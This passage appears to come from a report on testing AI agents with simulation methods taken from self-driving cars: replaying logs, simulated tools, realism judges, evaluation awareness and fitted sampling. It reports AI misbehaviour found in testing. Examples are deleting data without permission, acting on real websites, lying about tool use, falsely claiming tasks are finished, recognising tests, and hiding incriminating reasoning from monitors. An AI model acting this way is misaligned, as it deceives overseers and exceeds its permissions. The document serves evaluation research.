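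That is encouraging, because developers can repair a simulation but can't stop users from changing their habits. Developers can also measure the second bracket before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with its real record. For example, the shop could replay last month's chats with last month's agent. If the replayed agent makes half as many mistakes as the real one did, the shop should not trust a forecast for the new agent until it finds out why.

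OpenAI did this check with GPT-5.5 in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.6, and found a median environment error of 1.5. Several of the errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Frequent changes to the simulation improve its forecasts, but they also mean that fewer forecasts get tested.

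### Simulating the tools

For an agent, stopping after one reply does not avoid the replay problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 repeated the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. It had four aids:

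- It could read the original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same answer, including any temporary failure of a service. This helps less once the new model takes a different route.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. It could run commands there and return the real output.
- It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations to see what a typical response looks like.
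- It could read from network services, but not change anything on them.

For the returns agent, a shop could supply the equivalents: the original chat, a copy of the shop's database from that day, a log of past refund calls with their time-outs, and read-only access to parcel tracking. The refund log is the closest to fitted sampling because it shows how often the payment service fails, although a language model that uses the log may not reproduce that failure rate.

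To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of the same turn in random order and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the simulated version, so 50% means it could not tell them apart. The win rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains added up.

The 49.5% depends on the judge. The team alternately rewrote the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the simulator's instructions were tuned against this particular judge. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a win rate of 42% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% with the same judge. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore picked the real run about 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance, but a still stronger judge might do much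 better.

A win rate also doesn't directly measure misbehaviour. A simulation can look right and still give wrong test results, as with the cut-outs that de Gelder and Op den Camp simplified. The evidence on misbehaviour rates is more limited for simulated tool use than for chat. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding work with simulated tools, OpenAI found its rates of misbehaviour "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

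OpenAI has since used the method for three releases. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave the rate of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, as 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. In July, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of OpenAI's staff traffic showed an increase of similar size. This is the most direct check so far of a forecast for agents, but OpenAI did not publish the figures behind it.

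In September, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The comparison is more reliable than either rate because both models had the same tasks and simulated tools. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Astra's lower rate may therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

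### Whether the model can tell

Real openings also have the advantage that they don't look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that notices may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searching the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and searching that reasoning for metagaming, their term for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

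| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated traffic as a test.

The near-perfect detection of traditional tests is less alarming than it looks, because the detector mostly relied on obvious formatting, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py, and some of the tests were undisguised public maths and programming benchmarks. Recognising a test when asked also doesn't mean a model will think about it unprompted. The third row matters more, since metagaming appeared in at least 62% of runs in both groups of alignment tests, which check whether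 a model schemes or cheats.

With agents, the gap between simulated and real traffic has widened again. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra's habits rather than the simulation. OpenAI considers the win rate of 42.6% more informative for this reason. But Sol was the judge for that figure, so it does not show what Astra can detect. Astra's own rate in real traffic would show how much of the difference comes from the simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

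### Making invented tests more realistic

Testers also need situations that rarely occur in logs, such as an agent with an opportunity to sabotage safety research. To create them, they use tools like Anthropic's Petri, in which one language model (the auditor) simulates both the user and the tools for the model under test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models can recognize such tests from the environment, such as tool responses that look fake, and from the task itself. To separate the two, the institute took real tasks from its own staff's use of the coding agent Claude Code and had an improved version of Petri re-create them. The best of the tested models could tell the re-creations from the originals only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every model the researchers asked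 still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work. Better tools can't fix that, because a model may reasonably find it suspicious to be offered a chance to sabotage research.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) presents two techniques meant to close more of the gap. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts each message or tool response, a copy of the model under test explains what makes the draft look artificial, and the auditor revises it. Another copy then picks the more realistic version. In the main experiments, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, revised each twice, and used the best. The second, DISH, runs the model inside the real software of a coding agent, so the model's instructions and tool descriptions are genuine.

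They also report a realism win rate, but it is a harder test than OpenAI's. The judge, again a copy of the tested model, compares a whole audit with an unrelated real conversation, so the task can give the audit away as well as the environment. Over 149 scenarios, critique refinement raised the win rate for all four models:

| Model tested | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
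| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

DISH raised it from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 on a smaller set of coding scenarios, and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. With both techniques together, GPT-5.5 reached 9%.

These gains are real, but they started from a very low base. The choice of judge matters even more here than in OpenAI's tests. In a side experiment, ordinary audits won 66% of the time when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, but only 3% with Opus 4.7, so audits that seem real to current models may not seem real to later ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started each audit from the first message of a real coding session and compared it with that session. Even then, neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had come much closer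 to 50% with the same idea, but on older models.

As the conversations became more realistic, the auditor drifted away from the scenario it was supposed to test. The drift was especially large with GPT-5.5, where a score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's criticisms seldom mentioned the purpose of the audit, so following them tended to make the conversation more ordinary.

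The more realistic audits also found different faults. In the ordinary audits, the harmful request was often blunt, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. Sonnet went along more often when the auditor placed the same kind of harm inside routine work and built up to it gradually. A developer who ran only the blunt version would have missed these failures. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits, which no longer contained the extreme situations that had provoked it into drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

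### Testers without private logs

Only the company that runs a model has its logs. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to the publication of their chats. When the researchers used 100,000 of these conversations as openings, their forecasts for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

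This loss is surprisingly small for data two to three years out of date. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the old conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the models of 2023 did not show this behavior. The opening of a conversation only has to give the new model an occasion to misbehave. Individual forecasts are still rough, with 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

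An outside tester also can't read a commercial model's full reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat is a poor substitute for private data when testing agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the finding that errors are larger for these six is more credible than the factor of 37. They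 call for public collections of long conversations with tools, checked against private data as WildChat has been.

### Uses that no log contains

Even with perfect access to the logs, drift remains a problem. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks may explain some of the variation. They had drawn openings from a long period to guard against seasonal effects, and now think the most recent weeks might have been better.

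Changed inputs caused only modest errors in their study, but the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and people used them for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with substantially new abilities. If the shop's next agent can look at photographs, customers will start sending pictures of broken goods. Last month's chats contain only written descriptions, so replaying them would not test whether the agent mistakes a shadow for a crack. The shop would have to write those conversations itself and guess how common they will be.

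## Which conditions of the road method hold for agent environments

Replaying last month's chats and sampling from a fitted distribution both work only if next month's customers want much the same things. Fitted sampling also depends on four other conditions. A few measurable parameters must describe the situation, similar settings must give similar results, and testers must be able to reject impossible cases with little effort. The system under test must also not alter the test world or recognise it as a test. Roads meet these conditions fairly well, partly because of physics, and agent environments meet some of them by other means.

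### Who has proposed the transfer

The most explicit proposal comes from Coval, which sells software for testing voice agents that talk to customers by phone. Its founder, Brooke Hopkins, previously led a team at Waymo that built simulation tools. Hopkins (2024) presented the idea to software developers in *Building Robust Autonomous Conversational Agents with Simulation Techniques from Self Driving*. According to ZenML's summary of the talk, *Agent Testing and Evaluation Using Autonomous Vehicle Simulation Principles*, self-driving companies started with hand-written tests of single situations and found them too expensive to maintain. They moved to thousands of simulated cases, generated from logs or synthetic data, and counted how often the car braked hard or crashed. Hopkins wants agent developers to do the same with tasks such as booking an appointment. When Coval re-creates a recorded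 call, the simulated caller follows the recording until the agent departs from it, and then improvises.

Hopkins (2025), in *From Self-driving to Autonomous Voice Agents*, adds that a test needs only as much realism as its purpose requires. Text is enough for checking tool calls, while accents and background noise matter for reproducing failures from real calls. When a scenario fails, Hopkins recommends running it perhaps a hundred more times to see whether it fails once, half the time or nearly always.

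*From Self-Driving Cars to Voice AI* (2025), by the vendor Coval, mentions companies that achieve "95%+ reliability in production" but gives no data. It also admits that simulated callers can be impossibly polite when an agent malfunctions. Coval adopts large-scale simulation and failure counting from automated-vehicle testing, but does not describe fitting distributions to recorded calls.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), from a German software company, proposes a method closer to fitted sampling. The method assigns probabilities to everything in an AI system's domain and uses them to draw test cases. The worked example is a driverless train, but Wiesbrock expects the method to apply more widely.

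ZenML's summary also includes a short version of the objection from physics, that language agents face a more open-ended range of possibilities than cars, which are subject to physical constraints and road rules.

### Describing a case with a few parameters

A few angles, widths and curvatures determine the shape of a junction. A car is too heavy to change speed abruptly, so its speed at one moment is a good guide to its speed at the next. This is probably one reason de Gelder and colleagues could compress 53 numbers into four.

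Much of an agent environment is even easier to measure. The shop's database already holds the price, payment method and dates of every past order. Testers can handle categories by working with classes instead of distances, as Wiesbrock does. This method divides every attribute into classes, even the length of a stretch of track, and gives each class a probability. The engineer describes dependencies with formulas, and a program combines these with the probabilities into a joint distribution, so nobody has to enter a probability for every combination of classes. To produce a runnable test, the program draws a class and then a value within it.

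The customer's message is harder to sample from a fitted distribution. A tester can record its language, length and tone, but two messages that match on all three may ask for different things. OpenAI avoided this problem by reusing real messages, but that method can't produce new ones. The shop could combine the two approaches by fitting distributions to its database and taking the wording from its chats, as long as each message still matches the order it refers to.

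### Similar settings, similar results

If a lane becomes a centimetre wider, the forces on a car stay almost the same. This continuity justifies placing a bell curve around each recorded scenario and drawing new scenarios from it. But physics does not guarantee that the car's software also responds continuously. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested behaved inconsistently across related situations, and they conclude that testing cannot give strong guarantees until developers design autopilots to be consistent.

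In the shop, a small change in a customer's message can change the right action. Suppose the policy accepts only unopened goods. A customer who writes "I have not opened the box" should get a refund, and one who writes "I have now opened the box" should not, though the messages differ by one letter. Very different messages can also call for the same response, such as "The kettle is broken" and "I've tried three sockets and the water stays cold".

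Researchers usually try to get a better distance by using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings close together. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) use such distances to predict where a model will fail, based on its results on nearby cases. They tested the method on a system that detects other aircraft and on an image classifier for coloured digits, after removing some digits or colours from the classifier's training data. With the digits, the method worked better when the failures formed a pattern, such as every 7 or everything in cyan, than when they were ten random pairs of digit and colour.

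Even in this simple case, the distances were partly misleading. The descriptions of different digits lay closer together than those of different colours, which affected how quickly the search found the failures, even though the classifier receives only the images. Martin and colleagues did not test software agents, for which a missing "not" would matter far more.

Classes can help here as well. Wiesbrock recommends dividing them until the system fails about equally often throughout each class, but concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically. The shop's policy at least provides a starting point, because it states where the right action changes, such as between day 30 and day 31 or between unopened and opened boxes. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deliberately start the agent tasks in *LOGIGEN* close to such boundaries. An autopilot's boundaries, by contrast, are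 hidden in its software. However, a policy shows only where the right action changes. If long messages confuse an agent, nothing in the policy would lead a tester to separate them from short ones.

### Rejecting impossible cases

A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 8) ≈ 14 m to stop. If a simulated obstacle appears 10 m ahead and the car has no room to swerve, the tester can tell from this one-line calculation that the test is unfair and discard it.

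Rules can constrain agents in a similar way if somebody turns them into code. In LOGIGEN, a language model converts a written policy into database triggers, small programs that run whenever anyone tries to change a record. If the policy forbids a second refund for the same item, the database rejects it, whichever tool the agent uses. Zeng and colleagues call such limits "inescapable physical boundaries". The comparison is fair inside a test, because an agent can't bypass a working trigger, just as a car can't avoid friction. But the model that wrote the trigger may have translated the policy incorrectly.

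Zeng and colleagues also criticise generators that write a request to match a successful chain of tool calls, as RandomWorld does, for producing too few cases in which a rule stops the customer from getting what they want. LOGIGEN's own 20,000 tasks are for training. They helped raise a model's score on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%, but this gain does not show that the tasks resemble real use.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, apply logic to the tests themselves. From part of a company manual, a language model writes a task and a set of checks on the agent's tool calls, such as "look in the warehouse before ordering a new monitor". Separately, a model describes the manual's rules as a system of states and permitted actions. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then searches for two kinds of contradiction:

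- a sequence of calls that passes every check but breaks the rules, which suggests that the checks are too lenient or the rules too strict;
- a sequence that obeys the rules but fails a single check, which suggests the opposite.

The program repairs the checks or the rules until they agree, and people step in only when that fails. Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks in six domains this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. Requiring agreement is stricter than checking whether the code works, but the checks and the rules come from the same manual, so an error would still get through if the models misread a passage in the same way for both. MANTRA also favours parts of the manual that are underrepresented in earlier tasks, which improves coverage but does not show how often employees need each rule.

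Without such tools, checking can take a lot of human work. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) simulates customers who change their goals during a conversation. A language model wrote tasks for it in batches of ten to a fixed format, but people still reviewed every batch, partly to check that the tool calls had valid parameters and matched the database.

### An invented example: returns requested before delivery

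An impossible case is useless in road testing, but an agent in a shop may need to handle a case that only looks impossible. The figures in this example are invented.

Delivery takes 1 to 10 days, and a return request comes 1 to 30 days after the order. A sampler draws both numbers uniformly and independently, so there are 300 equally likely pairs. If delivery takes d days, d − 1 of the possible request days come before it. The probability of a request before delivery is therefore

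(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) / 300 = 45/300 = 15%.

The tester could discard these cases, just as one can discard junctions whose angles do not add up to 360 degrees, but this would distort the distribution of the remaining cases. Ten-day deliveries would lose nine of their 30 pairs, while one-day deliveries would lose none, so the share of ten-day deliveries would fall from 10% to 21/255, or 8.2%. The tests would contain too few of the slow deliveries that customers are likely to complain about.

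Discarding samples that look contradictory would also remove real situations. Suppose the sampler draws a delivery on day 8 and a request on day 3. The customer may have changed their mind and want to cancel. The parcel may have arrived on day 2, with the carrier recording it six days late. Or the customer may be claiming for damage to a parcel they have not received. The right action differs in each case, even though the two sampled dates are the same.

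**Fitting.** The shop looks at 1,000 past requests and finds that 60 came before the recorded delivery. That is 6%, so the independent sampler produced two and a half times too many. Employees read the 60 chats and sort them by cause:

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Right action | Share of tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After delivery | 94.0% | Apply the return policy | 70% | 1.34 |
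| Cancellation | 4.2% | Stop the parcel and refund | 10% | 0.42 |
| Delivery recorded late | 1.2% | Ask the carrier, then apply the policy | 10% | 0.12 |
| False claim | 0.6% | Refuse | 10% | 0.06 |

To constrain the dates, the sampler now draws the kind of request first and the dates afterwards. For an ordinary return, it draws the delivery time and the number of days from delivery to request, then adds them, so the request cannot come before the delivery. For a cancellation, it draws the delivery time from orders that customers cancelled. These probably include more slow deliveries than usual, because customers have more time to change their minds when delivery is slow.

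The program must also set up the database as it would have looked on the day of the request. On day 3, an order that will arrive on day 8 has the status "in transit" and no delivery date. A day 3 record of the day 8 delivery would be impossible, and might show the agent that it is in a test. For other odd records, the tester can use the shop's own software as a guide and discard any case with a record that the software would reject. The remaining cases might occur, so somebody has to decide what the agent should do in them.

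The generator labels each case with its cause and the right action when it creates the case, because a scoring program could not work them out from the dates. It also has to supply evidence, such as a photograph of the damaged goods or the carrier's tracking history. If a false claim looks exactly like a late delivery record, even a careful agent can only guess, and the test is invalid.

If false claims appeared at their real frequency, 500 tests would contain three on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. The shop therefore gives each kind of early request a tenth of the tests and corrects the failure rate with the weights in the last column. The weight for false claims is uncertain because it is based on six chats, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.3%.

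None of this requires physics, but people must read the chats and decide what the right action was. A program can reject an impossible road junction without information about how it was produced.

### Distributions that change

Berlin's junctions will look much the same next year, because rebuilding them is expensive. An agent's work can change within weeks, as Williams and colleagues saw when misbehaviour rates changed from week to week under the same model. A new agent can also change what people ask for. If customers learn that it grants refunds quickly, more will probably ask for one, so releasing the agent would make the shop's test distribution outdated.

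On the other hand, the shop can easily measure again. Huo and colleagues point out that developers can record the tool calls and observations of any agent, so the shop could refit its distributions every week, while a map company has to survey the streets again. The records need some work first, because they come in different formats and a long one can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure.

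The changes matter less when the domain is narrow. An agent that handles only returns within one country will mostly see shifts in the proportions of different kinds of request, which new weights can correct. A general assistant will also get kinds of request that nobody has made before.

### Test worlds that agents alter or recognise

In a driving simulation, the surrounding cars have to react to the car being tested, but that car cannot change the sampled road. An agent's job, by contrast, is to change its surroundings, and it will later read the records it has written. A fitted distribution can therefore describe only the start of an agent's test. After that, the result depends on how realistically the tools and the simulated customer respond.

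Simulated customers behave less like real ones than many testers assume. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models in the customer's role in 165 airline and retail tasks, keeping the agent and the scoring the same. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and seldom protested when the agent made a mistake, which made the tasks easier.

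Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with human customers. The gap ranged from 10 to 22 percentage points for the 16 models in their main comparison. It was 8 points between different groups of people, so the best simulators matched the human results almost as well as another group of people would have. A model's general ability was not a safe basis for choosing a simulator. GPT-5.1 reacted to mistakes more like people than any of the other 15 models did, but its gap was 17 points. The human participants were paid to play customers, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

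A simulated car also can't affect anything outside its simulator, but an agent under test may be able to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, for example by submitting a sensitive form.

Unlike conventional autopilots, language models reason about whether they are in a test, and drawing more variants of a scenario may not stop them from recognising one. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests because the model often stated that it was being tested. The tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, and Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the variants where it did not say so. If a scenario's premise reveals that it is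 a test, varying the names, dates and amounts will not hide that. Fitted distributions can remove smaller clues, such as a shop with seven customers or prices that are all round numbers.

### How much depends on physics

Road layouts are weak evidence that fitted sampling needs physics, because geometry, building regulations and cost shape them more than physics does. Friction limits how hard other drivers can brake, but physics doesn't determine how they behave, such as whether they look at their phones. Engineers therefore had to record real drivers, just as a shop has to record real customers.

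Software also has hard limits. An agent permitted to refund at most 100 euros cannot refund more, and a tool will reject a call in the wrong format. In the cases without physics, the quality of the measurements mattered more than hard limits did. Impressions generated realistic file sizes because its developers had data from 60,000 computers. Synthea simulates illnesses that follow biology, but its treatments came from guidelines instead of real records, and their simulated outcomes were far from the real ones.

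Still, physics has two advantages for testers that a database schema lacks. Physical limits hold everywhere, whereas a tester who has modelled one shop's rules must redo much of the work for the next shop. Physical continuity also makes it reasonable to assume that a lane width nobody measured will give results close to those for similar widths, but a schema doesn't justify a similar assumption about the meaning of a sentence. The lack of physics therefore explains trouble with customers' messages better than it explains trouble with orders and payments.

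Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this, which would run the same agents in fitted and unfitted environments and compare both sets of results with real use. Zhou and colleagues changed only the customer. OpenAI compared sampled conversations with hand-picked prompts, but for chat replies rather than environments.

*NexForge* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from training. It generated practice tasks for agents, leaving out one ingredient at a time. The individual tasks were worst without the work scenarios, and often lacked files the agent should have had. But leaving out the profile that shapes the mix of tasks led to a lower score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than leaving out the scenarios did. The mix therefore mattered more than the quality of individual tasks, at least for training, although the paper does not show that its mix matches what people ask agents to do.
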